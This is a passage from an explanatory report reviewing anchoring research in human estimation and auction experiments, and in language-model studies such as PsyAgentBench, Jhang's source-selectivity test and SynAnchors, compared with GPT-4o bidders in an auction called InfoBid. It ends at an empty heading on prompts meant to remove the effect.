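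Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019) ran a more decisive test in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*. They gave 316 people a bottle of wine and had each one roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. Participants said whether they would sell the wine at that price, then stated the lowest price they would accept. Because they had rolled the die themselves, they were unlikely to think the number was a clue to the wine's value.

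Each extra euro on the die raised the average selling price by about 2 cents. This is equivalent to an anchoring index of 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.14. The experiment detected no effect, and its results make an index near the 0.4 or 0.5 of the factual experiments very unlikely for this task.

Ioannidis and colleagues suspect that participants in earlier studies moved toward the anchor because they thought it was informative. Some evidence supports this. In one of Chapman and Johnson's experiments, a third of participants thought that an anchor based on their social security number was informative, and in another, 57 per cent thought the experimenter wanted the number to influence them. Ioannidis and colleagues also compared 19 studies in which people's valuations had real consequences. Anchors had a sizeable effect when they were informative or when people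 could have mistaken them for informative, but the effect was close to zero when they were obviously random.

However, Ioannidis and colleagues counted the anchors as transparently random in only two of the 19 studies, their own and that of Fudenberg and colleagues. The result also depends on how they classified the others. Yoon and Fong (2019) told participants that the price would be "determined randomly" from numbers on a card, and still found an effect of about 0.58 standard deviations. Ioannidis and colleagues put this study in the doubtful category because the instructions did not rule out a connection between the card and the true price. This is defensible, but someone who took the instructions at face value would count the study as good evidence that random numbers affect valuations.

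Even if Ioannidis and colleagues are right, participants in the social security number study still made a mistake, because their digits had no bearing on the price of chocolate. On their account, the participants would have misjudged how informative the number was, and people who judged this correctly would not be drawn toward the number at all. This matters for InfoBid because GPT-4o was right to treat the tier average as informative.

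### Which human result to compare with a model

Although InfoBid is an auction, experiments on factual estimation are a better human comparison than those on willingness to pay. InfoBid's bidders have no tastes to consult, and one that doesn't know its value has to estimate a number that already exists. Its task is more like guessing the height of Everest than deciding what a bottle of wine is worth. Anchoring in people is well established for factual estimates. The tier average is also the kind of reference value that influences people most, because it is on the same scale as the answer and isn't random.

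In those experiments, people as a group usually cover between a quarter and a half of the distance to the anchor. The two InfoBid bidders described earlier covered the full distance, an index of 1, since their averages differed by about 0.005 and so did their bids. Two quoted cases can't show how GPT-4o usually behaved, but if most of its bids were like these, it moved considerably further towards the anchor than people typically do.

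That would not necessarily make GPT-4o more biased than people. Participants in the factual experiments generally know something about the question, which limits how far their estimates move toward the anchor. InfoBid's bidders had no such knowledge, so the excess weight (the part that the information in the average does not justify) could be small or zero even with an index of 1.

The human figures may also reflect some outright copying. The average answers would give an index of 0.4 if 40 per cent of people repeated the anchor exactly and the rest ignored it, or if everyone moved 40 per cent of the way towards it. However, the usual procedure discourages copying, because asking whether the true value is higher or lower than 65 strongly suggests that it isn't 65. InfoBid includes no such question and presents the average as a fact about the bidder's own group.

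## Human bidders and estimators shown a price or another person's estimate

In the human experiments closest to InfoBid's disclosed average, people see others' bids for an item, the seller's asking price, or another person's estimate of the answer. These numbers usually deserve some weight, but it is hard to work out how much.

### Posted prices in repeated auctions

Economists often run auctions to find out what people would pay for something, and many economists repeat the auction several times with the same people. For example, everyone bids on a coffee mug, the experimenter posts the price, and everyone bids again. A random draw at the end decides which round counts, so nobody buys more than one mug. Repetition gives people practice with the rules, but they also see a price before every round except the first.

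In a second-price auction, a bidder who knows what the item is worth to her should ignore the posted price, because her best bid is her own value whatever the others do. If bids drift toward posted prices, bidders are either learning something from the prices or being swayed by them for no good reason.

List and Shogren (1999), in *Price Information and Bidding Behavior in Repeated Second-Price Auctions*, examined bids from more than forty repeated second-price auctions. Posted prices influenced the median bid of inexperienced bidders, but not of experienced bidders or of people bidding on familiar goods. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that the goods included sandwiches with different risks of containing harmful germs. They describe the influence of prices as small, and absent when bidders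 had more information about the goods.

This is roughly how sensible people would behave. Someone who doesn't know how risky a sandwich is can take a high price as a sign that others think it is safe, and needs that sign less after reading the facts. The result is therefore weak evidence for anchoring in the strict sense.

Corrigan and Rousu (2006), in *Posted Prices and Bid Affiliation*, controlled the prices more directly by planting two high bidders in some sessions of their experiment with 101 students. The students bid in ten rounds for a chocolate bar and ten for a mug with their university's logo, and saw the two highest bids after each round. The planted bidders bid between $8.60 and $9.30 for the mug, which cost roughly $4 in the campus shop, or between $1.60 and $1.90 for the chocolate bar, which cost about 65 cents nearby.

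The table shows the real students' bids in rounds 1 and 9. Corrigan and Rousu avoided round 10 because people sometimes behave unusually in the last round of an experiment.

| Item | Planted bidders | Average bid, round 1 | Average bid, round 9 | Median bid, round 1 | Median bid, round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | No | $1.04 | $1.48 | $1.00 | $1.23 |
| Mug | Yes | $1.26 | $2.65 | $0.72 | $1.00 |
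| Chocolate bar | No | $0.39 | $0.39 | $0.25 | $0.40 |
| Chocolate bar | Yes | $0.28 | $0.62 | $0.25 | $0.50 |

The average bid for the $4 mug rose by 95 cents more when the planted bidders were present than when they were absent. The posted price was more than $7 above the students' starting bids, so after seeing eight rounds of high prices the students had closed only about 13 per cent of the gap. For the chocolate bar the figure is about 25 per cent. The increases also varied a good deal between students. At least half of those who faced planted bidders were still offering a dollar or less for the mug in round 9, so some of the others must have raised their bids considerably.

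Learning about quality can't explain much of this, since mugs are familiar objects. But students might have been unsure what this particular mug would cost in a shop. The bookstore at Kenyon College, one of the three universities, stocked 27 kinds of mug at prices from $3.33 to $14.62, and a student who would otherwise have to pay $9 for the same mug has reason to bid more for it.

That justification is much weaker for the chocolate bar. Of the 37 students who faced planted bidders, 3 offered more than the shop price of 65 cents in round 1 and 13 did so in round 9. Among the 64 students who bid without planted bidders, the number rose from 9 to 13.

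Bids may have risen for reasons other than anchoring. Some people enjoy winning, and they can see from a high posted price how much they would have to bid to win. Others may have decided that they had no chance and stopped taking their bids seriously. A student who bids $1 for a 65-cent chocolate bar while two people are bidding over $1.60 will not have to pay. Corrigan and Rousu doubt that this second explanation was the main cause, because the lowest bidders would then have raised their bids the most, and they didn't.

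The students also seem to have learned to distrust the planted bidders. Those who had met them in the chocolate rounds raised their mug bids by only 37 cents, compared with 44 cents for students who never met them. Apparently people follow a number less once they have reason to think its source is unreliable.

### Lotteries, vinegar and other private tastes

A lottery is a better test than a mug because bidders can see the odds and prizes, so they can learn from a high price only that other people like the gamble. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, proposed that bidders have only a vague idea of what such things are worth to them and use the market price to help them decide. They called this "shaping" and found direct evidence of it in their lottery auctions.

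Loomes and colleagues (2007) describe a related result from Knetsch, Tang and Thaler, who auctioned mugs to groups of ten. Buyers' offers rose from round to round in second-price auctions, where the posted price is close to the highest bid, and fell in ninth-price auctions, where it is close to the lowest. A change in how attractive the mugs were can't explain both trends, but buyers could still have been using the price to guess what a mug would cost elsewhere.

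People who move toward a price may be correcting a mistake rather than being influenced by the price. Suppose someone values a lottery ticket at £5 but asks £8 for it, and the market price turns out to be £6. She has missed a good sale. If she corrects her mistake by lowering her asking price to £5, an observer who doesn't know her true value will see her moving toward the market price.

Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, separated the two explanations. They put people with quite different lotteries in the same market, without telling them that the lotteries differed, and kept the price between £7 and £9. Some people held a lottery that paid £2 or £9 and was worth £3.40 on average. They could sell at an excellent price in nearly every round, so they had no costly mistakes to correct, but the price still shaped how much they asked for.

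In another part of the experiment, 204 people owned a lottery with a 5 per cent chance of £50 and a 95 per cent chance of £1. Before naming a selling price, they predicted the price in another group by picking from a list of ranges. One list began with "£20 or more" and the other with £1 to £2, though both covered every possible price. The median person who saw the high list then refused to sell for £10.05, compared with £5.40 for the low list. Eight rounds of trading narrowed the gap, but market prices still averaged £6.33 in the high-list group and £4.38 in the low-list group.

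In *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, Tufano (2008) paid students to drink a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade. All 200 had tasted a sample, so they knew how bad it was. In each of six rounds, they stated the payment they would need to drink a larger glass, then saw the median figure for their group of five or seven. Tufano estimated that people moved 77 per cent of the way to the last price each time.

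That estimate is probably too high. If each person's answers varied randomly around a fixed value and nobody paid attention to the price, someone who gave an unusually high answer would still tend to give a lower one next time. This would look like movement toward the price. In Tufano's equation, random variation alone could produce a figure of about 100 per cent.

A comparison between groups is more convincing. In round 1, a student's group accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in answers, about what chance would produce. By round 6, it accounted for 57 per cent. The groups had moved apart, each towards its own price, which random variation in individual answers would not cause.

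Before the first round, Tufano had also asked the students whether they would drink the mixture again for an arbitrary price of 5p, 25p or £1.25, depending on their group. Tufano's price had no significant effect on the payment they asked for, although the same students followed a price that came from their peers. Perhaps they took other people's answers as a guide to what was reasonable, even about their own dislike of vinegar.

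Not every experiment finds that bids move toward posted prices. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found little support for this effect but strong support for the idea that people lower their bids after a bad result. *A Note on Bid Affiliation in Repeated Random Nth Price Auction* reports auctions of white beans in Spain in which posted prices generally did not affect bids. In these auctions, a random draw decides which bid sets the price, so the posted price is not always near the highest bid.

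Corrigan and Rousu also cite an experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin in which the researchers assigned each bidder a value, as InfoBid does under full disclosure. Posted prices did not influence these bidders. This fits the general pattern that prices matter most to people who are unsure what the item is worth to them.

### Irrelevant numbers in auctions

Ivanova-Stenzel and Seres (2019), in *Are Strategies Anchored?*, tested whether irrelevant numbers influence bidders who know exactly what an item is worth to them. They assigned values between 30 and 90 to 232 students, who bid in pairs in 20 auctions and saw no results until the end. Some students played first-price auctions. Others played Dutch auctions, in which they watched a price fall on a clock and stopped it at the amount they wanted to bid.

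The students saw up to two irrelevant numbers. One was a group number, drawn from an urn, which only determined whom they played against. The other was the highest bid allowed or, in the Dutch auctions, the clock's starting price. All of these limits and starting prices were above 90, the highest possible value, so bidders could learn nothing from them about what the item was worth. Ivanova-Stenzel and Seres still call them "informative" because they restrict what people can bid.

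| Irrelevant number | Auction | Change in average bid |
|---|---|---|
| Group number from 91 to 120, compared with none | First-price | +3.4 |
| Group number from 1 to 29, compared with none | First-price | +4.5 |
| Bid limit of 95, compared with none | First-price | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Bid limit of 115, compared with 95 | First-price | +4.1 |
| Starting price of 115, compared with 95 | Dutch | −3.9 |

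For comparison, the standard theory predicts a bid of 45 from someone with a value of 60.

These results are hard to interpret because low group numbers raised bids about as much as high ones did. If bids moved toward numbers that people had just seen, a group number of 15 should have lowered them. Bids after high and low numbers differed by only 0.13, although the numbers themselves were about 90 apart, so the anchoring index is close to zero.

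Having a group number may have raised bids whatever the number was, perhaps because drawing a chip from an urn made students more aware that they had an opponent. Alternatively, the students without a number may have happened to be cautious. There were only 24 of them, all from one session, and both group-number results depend on comparing other students with them. Each student made 20 bids, but someone who bids cautiously once will probably do so again, so 20 bids from one student are weaker evidence than one bid from each of 20 students.

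The bid limit and the starting price had opposite effects even though the numbers were the same. Ivanova-Stenzel and Seres suggest that a higher starting price gives people more time (about ten seconds here) to think while the clock runs down, and that thinking makes them bid less. If so, a number can influence a decision through the procedure it belongs to, and a researcher who looked only at the size of the effect would miss this.

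In a later paper, *Anchored Strategic Reasoning*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Seres (2022) propose that irrelevant numbers affect decisions by changing people's beliefs about what others will do. If a high number makes a bidder in a first-price auction expect a higher bid from her rival, she should raise her own. In other situations, the same kind of belief would move a decision away from the number. A firm that expects a competitor to produce a lot does best to produce less, so a high number that raised its forecast of the competitor's output could lower its own output.

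This theory doesn't fit the group numbers well, because it implies that high numbers should raise bids more than low ones. But it helps explain why results from first-price auctions may not apply to InfoBid, whose second-price rules make beliefs about rivals irrelevant to the best bid. The average could still affect a bid by changing the bidder's estimate of its own value, which seems to have happened with GPT-4o.

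Other auction studies also report that bids are affected by numbers bidders should ignore or put in context. Corrigan and Rousu describe an experiment by Nunes and Boatwright in which people bid on a music CD near a stall selling sweatshirts. The average bid was $7.29 when the sweatshirt's price was $10 and $9.00 when it was $80. The higher price raised the average bid by almost a quarter, but the anchoring index was only about 0.02.

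In *Framing effects on bidding behavior in experimental first-price sealed-bid money auctions*, Skillman and Vernarelli (2016) auctioned money and divided the winner's payoff into a prize and a bonus. They found strong evidence of anchoring, even though bidders could have worked out the value by adding the two figures.

### Asking prices and earlier sales

*Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (Northcraft and Neale, 1987) reports the house-price experiment, mentioned earlier, on which psychologists disagree. Estate agents and students visited a real house and received a thick packet of information about it, including details of other properties. The packets differed only in the asking price, which the researchers set about 12 per cent below or above a professional valuation of $74,900.

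| Asking price | Estate agents' average valuation | Students' average valuation |
|---|---|---|
| $65,900 | $67,811 | $63,571 |
| $83,900 | $75,190 | $72,196 |

The anchoring index is 0.41 for the agents and 0.48 for the students. Yet few of the agents named the asking price as a main consideration.

Some of this movement may be reasonable for the students, since they knew little about local property and the seller presumably knew more. The agents had much less to learn from the asking price, so they should have given it much less weight than the students, but they gave it only slightly less. Even though the correct weight for each group is unknown, this suggests that the agents relied on the asking price too much, though the groups were small.

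Beggs and Graddy (2009), in *Anchoring Effects*, looked for anchoring outside the laboratory, in the prices of paintings that had been auctioned more than once. Paintings that once sold for a lot tend to sell for a lot again, but this alone does not show anchoring. A high earlier price may reflect qualities that buyers can see but a researcher's data do not record, such as a striking composition, and those qualities would raise the later price too.

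Beggs and Graddy therefore separated an earlier price into parts. They used details such as the artist and the size of the painting to estimate what a work of that kind would have sold for at the time. If the painting sold for more than that, the surplus might be a sign of unrecorded quality. But a price that was high only because the painting sold during an art market boom is not evidence of its quality.

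Beggs and Graddy found that a painting last sold in a boom tends to sell for more than an equally good one last sold in a slump, among both Impressionist and contemporary works. Suppose two paintings would each be worth £100,000 now, but one last sold for £150,000 and the other for £60,000. Buyers who ignored this history would pay the same for both, yet the first tends to sell for more. This is better evidence of anchoring in the strict sense than the raw effect of an earlier price would be, because the method tries to remove the information in that price that buyers have good reason to use. However, the result depends on how well the statistical model captures quality, and it does not show who is anchoring. Sellers who refuse to let a painting go for less than they paid could produce some of the effect.

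### Taking advice

Research on advice has a design that measures the weight on a reference value more directly. In a judge-advisor experiment, one person, the judge, makes a first estimate, then sees someone else's estimate and gives a final answer. Researchers calculate the weight of advice as follows:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the judge first guesses that a treaty dates from 1800, hears 1850 from the adviser and settles on 1815, the weight is 15 ÷ 50, or 0.3. This is again the fraction of the way that a person moves toward the reference value. Unlike the anchoring index, it doesn't require assuming that two groups would have started from the same estimate, because each judge's first estimate is recorded. But stating a first estimate may make people reluctant to abandon it.

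People shown another person's estimate usually move towards it less than they should. In *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) found that people typically moved about 20 to 30 per cent of the way to the advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found similarly small shifts in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, where students estimated the dates of historical events. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2023) found that people moved about 39 per cent of the way on average.

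If the judge and the adviser are equally accurate and make their errors independently, the correct weight on the adviser's estimate is 0.5, as in the earlier example of the two car valuations. Most people give it less, which Yaniv and Kleinberger call egocentric discounting. A judge knows the reasons for her own estimate but sees only the adviser's conclusion.

Under the same assumptions, giving the advice and one's own estimate equal weight reduces the typical error by about 29 per cent compared with ignoring the advice, while giving the advice a weight of 0.3 reduces it by about 24 per cent. People who give advice too little weight therefore still get most of the benefit, and may see little evidence in their results that they should have given it more.

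When advice is bad enough, the usual finding reverses and people give it too much weight. In *On the Inability to Ignore Useless Advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) gave judges advice so poor that they should have ignored it, but the judges still moved their estimates toward it. Schultze and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, and the strict sense of the term clearly applies here because the correct weight was zero.

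People can thus give too little weight to good evidence and too much to a worthless number. The size of the shift alone doesn't show which error they have made, because whether a shift counts as anchoring depends on the quality of the advice. A judge who always moves 30 per cent of the way towards an adviser's estimate moves too little if the adviser is as accurate as she is. If their errors are independent and the adviser's are typically twice as large as hers, the advice should get a quarter of the weight that she gives her own estimate, because the best weights fall with the square of the error. The correct weight on the advice is then only 0.2, and she moves too far. If the adviser is guessing at random, she shouldn't move at all.

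The same problem arises in comparing GPT-4o with people. If we take the estimate of about 0.75 from the "high" label alone as a rough starting point, the bidder that adopted the average it was given, about 0.666, gave that average a weight of 1. People typically give advice a weight of 0.39. But the average was exact, unlike advice, which can be wrong, and the bidder had no evidence that its own value was above or below it. A person who gave it the typical weight would therefore have ended up at about 0.72, a worse estimate than GPT-4o's.

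## Language models shown numbers that carry no information

InfoBid never showed its bidders a meaningless number. Other researchers have tested language models with such numbers, mostly on factual questions. Recent models mostly ignore an irrelevant number when they already have an answer of their own, but a model without one may repeat whatever number it sees.

### Known facts and invented quantities

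In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) reran classic psychology experiments on language models in a set of tests called PsyAgentBench. The anchoring test used one model, gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and run. Some questions asked for real quantities that the model could have learned in training, and others asked about commodities that Bose had invented.

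Language models are trained on text that describes anchoring experiments, so a model that recognises such an experiment might reproduce the well-known result because it is expected. Bose therefore ran every question in two ways, once as a routine estimation task and once with a prompt saying it was part of a study of anchoring bias. Some prompts also gave the model a one-sentence personality, either sceptical and independent-minded or warm and cooperative. The table shows the median anchoring index in each condition.

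| Questions | Prompt mentions anchoring | Sceptical | No personality | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real quantities | No | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Real quantities | Yes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Invented quantities | No | 0.901 | 0.951 | 0.955 |
| Invented quantities | Yes | 0.980 | 1.010 | 1.005 |

People typically score about 0.49 on factual questions, so the model scored far below them on real quantities and far above them on invented ones. The zeros are medians, however, so the anchor could have moved the answers to as many as 40 per cent of the real questions and the median index would still be zero.

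The model doesn't seem to have been acting out the experiment, although it was capable of doing so. In another PsyAgentBench test, scripted participants all gave the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, as in Solomon Asch's studies of conformity. gpt-oss-120B never went along with them when the prompt presented the task as routine, but did so 83 per cent of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment. When a prompt named anchoring, however, the model still gave its own answers to the real questions.

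Bose offers two interpretations of the results on invented quantities. The model may copy the anchor mechanically, which would explain why mentioning anchoring bias did not lower the index. Or it may be making rational use of the only signal it has. If someone asks how many tonnes of an imaginary mineral a country exports, and the only figure in the question is 5,000, a sensible person might also answer 5,000.

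Neither the index nor accuracy can distinguish these readings, because both readings predict an index of about 1 and an imaginary mineral has no true export figure. One minor result counts against pure copying. On 3 to 4 per cent of the invented questions, the anchor was implausibly small and the model gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger instead of repeating it.

Bose also argues that gpt-oss-120B lacks people's tendency to rely partly on an anchor when they have partial knowledge. People who vaguely remember the length of the Mississippi move their estimates part of the way toward the anchor, whereas the model either kept its estimate or adopted the anchor.

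This conclusion seems premature, because the questions covered only the two extremes. A model that gave the anchor more weight the less it knew would also score 0 on facts it was sure of and about 1 on quantities that don't exist. Finding out whether a model also scores in between would require questions it can partly answer, and Bose acknowledges that such questions are needed to tell bias from rational use of the anchor.

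The second explanation, that the models were rationally using the only signal they had, fits InfoBid's bidders even better, because the number they were shown was a true average for their own group.

### One number, two sources

A better way to separate copying from sensible inference is to keep the number the same and change what the model is told about its origin. Jhang (2026) ran such an experiment in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, published in November 2026. A model that weighs evidence should ignore a number described as random and give some weight to one described as reliable, while a model that merely copies should treat both alike.

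The main test used 50 factual questions with known numerical answers. For each question, Jhang set a high anchor at 1.5 times the true value and a low anchor at the true value divided by 1.5. If the answer was 1,000, the anchors were 1,500 and about 667. In some prompts, Jhang said the number came from an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true value was higher or lower. Other prompts attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source". Jhang sent each prompt to the model separately, so the two versions never appeared together.

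Jhang measured the effect with a logarithmic version of the anchoring index:

log anchoring index = [ln(estimate with high anchor) − ln(estimate with low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Values of 0 and 1 mean the same on the log index as on the ordinary index. If the model answers 1,100 after the high anchor and 900 after the low one, the log index is about 0.25 and the ordinary index is 0.24.

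The two versions give very different results when a model makes a huge mistake. Suppose it answers correctly after the low anchor but confuses thousands with millions after the high one. The ordinary index for that question is then about 1,200, enough to dominate the average of all 50 questions. The log index is about 8.5, which is still large but distorts the average less.

Source selectivity is the index for the "reliable" number minus the index for the random one. Zero means the model responded equally to both, and a positive value means it followed the number more when it came with a recommendation. Selectivity does not measure accuracy. As Jhang points out, all the anchors were wrong, so a model that knew the answer could reasonably ignore both and score zero.

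The table shows the average indices when the model gave a single estimate, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The model also answered ten practice questions without anchors, and the table shows how many of those answers Jhang counted as already known.

| Model | Already known | Index, random number | Index, "reliable" number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
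| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 80% | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 85% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 40% | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ignored the random numbers but moved their estimates almost halfway toward the same numbers when they came from a reliable source, much as a careful estimator would. This gives both models a selectivity of about 0.47.

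A model that knows the answers can easily ignore a random number, so Jhang set a rule in advance to drop any model that knew too many of the practice answers from the formal anchoring tests. This removed GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, so their figures in the table are only descriptive. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120B remained in the formal test for random anchors, and neither showed a statistically significant effect. Jhang included Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, only for comparison.

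The Claude Sonnet 5.5 result is the most informative of these. If the model knew 70 per cent of the answers and moved as far as people typically do on the rest, its index would be about 0.15, which is above the top of its confidence interval. This suggests that knowledge isn't the only reason for the low score, although the calculation is rough because the 70 per cent comes from the practice questions.

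The index of 0.95 for Qwen3-8B is poor evidence that the model copied random numbers almost completely, because the interval runs from below zero to more than 2. Taken at face value, the model's two indices would also mean that it followed random numbers and moved away from reliable ones, which is hard to believe. Noise is a likelier explanation. Jhang's high and low anchors differ only by a factor of 2.25, and each average rests on one main answer per question and condition. If an unsure model happens to answer twice as high with the high anchor as with the low one, for reasons unrelated to the anchor, the index for that question is 0.85.

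The same problem affects gpt-oss-120B, whose interval for random numbers ranges from strong movement away from the anchor to almost complete copying. Its results were steadier when Jhang asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them. The index was then 0.20 for random numbers (interval 0.03 to 0.42) and 0.28 for "reliable" ones.

These figures help a little with the question Bose left open, because they come from the same model. It could answer about 40 per cent of Jhang's practice questions. If it had repeated the number it was shown whenever it couldn't answer, its index for random numbers should have been around 0.6. The five-estimate result is clearly lower. Perhaps the model gave the numbers less weight because the prompt called them random, or perhaps it could make a rough estimate even where it couldn't answer correctly. Both explanations make blind copying less likely, though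 asking for five estimates may also have changed the result. There is still little sign that the model distinguished between the two sources, since 0.28 is not reliably higher than 0.20.

The larger models may also have given too much weight to the "reliable" source. If GPT-6.1 Sol had kept its correct answers, which made up 80 per cent of the total, and repeated the source's number for the rest, its index would have been about 0.2. Its index was 0.43, so it probably replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. Giving some weight to a source described as reliable is reasonable, and the model had no way to detect that the description was false, so this failing, if it is one, differs from being influenced by a random number.

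According to Jhang, *AnchorBench*, a benchmark built by Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues (2026), also tests plausible and irrelevant anchors separately, and it introduces them through several parts of the prompt.

### Earlier results, including GPT-4o's

Thirty of Jhang's 50 questions came from SynAnchors, a dataset that Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. They used it to test eleven models, all released in 2024 or the first half of 2025. The results are out of date as a guide to current systems, but they include GPT-4o, the model InfoBid used for its bidders.

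Sixty of the questions in SynAnchors follow the usual procedure for human participants. A model might have to judge whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimate how many there are. The other 40 put an unrelated number before the question. A model might read that a slot machine stopped on 114, and then have to estimate the weight of a pelican in kilograms.

Huang and colleagues asked each comparison question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one (30 times for Qwen3). They counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. For unrelated numbers, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20 per cent in the answer. The table shows eight of the eleven models.

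| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

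GPT-4o's index of 0.34 is somewhat below the human average and far below the index of 1 for the two InfoBid bidders discussed earlier. So GPT-4o didn't automatically repeat any number it was shown, and something about the auction must have made it more likely to do so. The obvious candidate is that the auctioneer presented the average as a fact about the bidder's own group.

The unrelated numbers give the cleanest test, because a number from a slot machine carries no information about pelicans. GPT-4o's answers changed on only about five of those 40 questions. The comparison questions are a less clean test, because a model might take the 2,500 in the question about fjords as a hint, and its own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" stays in the conversation when it makes its estimate. If it wrongly replied "Higher", the right estimate would contradict that reply.

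Even the count for unrelated numbers may be too high, because the measure ignores direction. Suppose a model usually gives a pelican's weight as 8 kg, but gives 6 kg when the prompt mentions the slot machine. The answer has changed by 25 per cent, so it would count as anchored even though it moved away from 114. The measure for comparison questions also ignores direction, because Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of each index. A question on which the high anchor produced lower estimates therefore added to the average instead of reducing it.

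The choice of questions probably also made the rates higher than they would be for a typical set, because Huang and colleagues looked for questions that models couldn't already answer and that would bring out anchoring.

*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) avoids some of these problems by looking at the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer, not only the answer it produces. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 60 per cent without an anchor and 45 per cent with one. It may well produce the same answer both times, so an index based on its answers would be zero even though the anchor had some influence. Across six open models, the anchoring effects measured this way were mostly positive and varied a lot from model to model. An index of exactly zero, like the one for gpt-oss-120B on real quantities, therefore doesn't rule out an influence too small to change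 the answer.

### Knowledge and confidence

The simplest explanation of these results is that models anchor when they don't know the answer. Another 2026 study, by Pagliaro, is consistent with this. It measured eleven biases in eight models and, according to Bose, found only weak anchoring on factual quantities. Pagliaro also found that, for most of the biases, the wording of the prompt added more uncertainty than chance variation between runs, so a result from a single wording calls for caution.

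However, confidence may matter more than knowledge in resisting an anchor. Owusu and Feldman (2026), as reported in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), found that models can resist an anchor when they are confident of a wrong answer, and that less confident models can be swayed even when their original answer was right.

If two models are asked how many bones a horse has, the correct answer is about 205. The first model gives nearly all its probability to 180. The second gives slightly more probability to 205 than to each of a dozen other figures. Both are then shown an irrelevant 300. The first model still answers 180, because a small change in probability leaves that answer far ahead. The second may give a higher answer, because a small change can put one of the alternatives ahead of 205. A test that counted only correct answers would miss the first model's resistance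 and might mistake the second model's shift for ignorance.

When a number is informative, a model can reasonably rely on it more if it is less confident in its own answer. But if low confidence makes the model follow random numbers, the model is anchoring in the strict sense.

Owusu and Feldman also found that anchoring depends on post-training, the later stage of development in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Two models that learned the same facts could therefore respond differently to the same anchor. This is another reason for caution about Bose's contrast between real and invented quantities, which changed what gpt-oss-120B could know and presumably also its confidence.

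### Do size and reasoning help?

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models anchor less. Huang and colleagues found that larger models anchored less than smaller ones, and that the two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had the lowest overall rates. Takenami and colleagues (2025) also found less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations. But Lou and Sun's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found, according to Jhang, that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even with instructions to reason step by step.

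Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of number involved. Huang and colleagues describe Lou and Sun's hints as including facts and expert opinions, and a good estimator should often follow an expert. In Jhang's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ignored random numbers but moved a long way toward supposedly reliable ones. Researchers who tested these models with only one kind of number would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether powerful models are still highly susceptible to anchoring, depending on which kind they used.

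Two problems weaken the evidence that size itself helps models resist anchoring. In the SynAnchors results, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are nearly the same size, yet their average indices are 0.61 and 0.39, a larger gap than the one between Llama 3.1 8B and any of the bigger models. Larger models also tend to know more, which would lower their indices even if they were no better at ignoring irrelevant numbers.

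Huang and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing unfamiliar questions, but newer models can answer most of them. Six of Jhang's ten practice questions came from SynAnchors, and Jhang asked each of the ten twice without an anchor. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80 per cent, so it must have answered correctly in at least two-thirds of its attempts at those six. A fair comparison of old and new models would need new questions, chosen so that each model was about equally uncertain of the answers.

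The case for reasoning has a similar weakness. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than GPT-4o on the comparison questions, but the two models differ in much more than whether they reason. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse on the unrelated numbers, by about one question in 40. Jhang made a more useful comparison by testing one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at two levels of effort. The random numbers had almost no effect at either level, so there was almost nothing for extra reasoning to correct. With "reliable" numbers, the index was 0.22 at low effort and 0.01 at high effort. More reasoning may have helped the model use its own knowledge instead of a false source, but the intervals overlap slightly, and the difference was smaller when Jhang asked for five estimates (0.24 against 0.16).

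### Prompts meant to remove the effect

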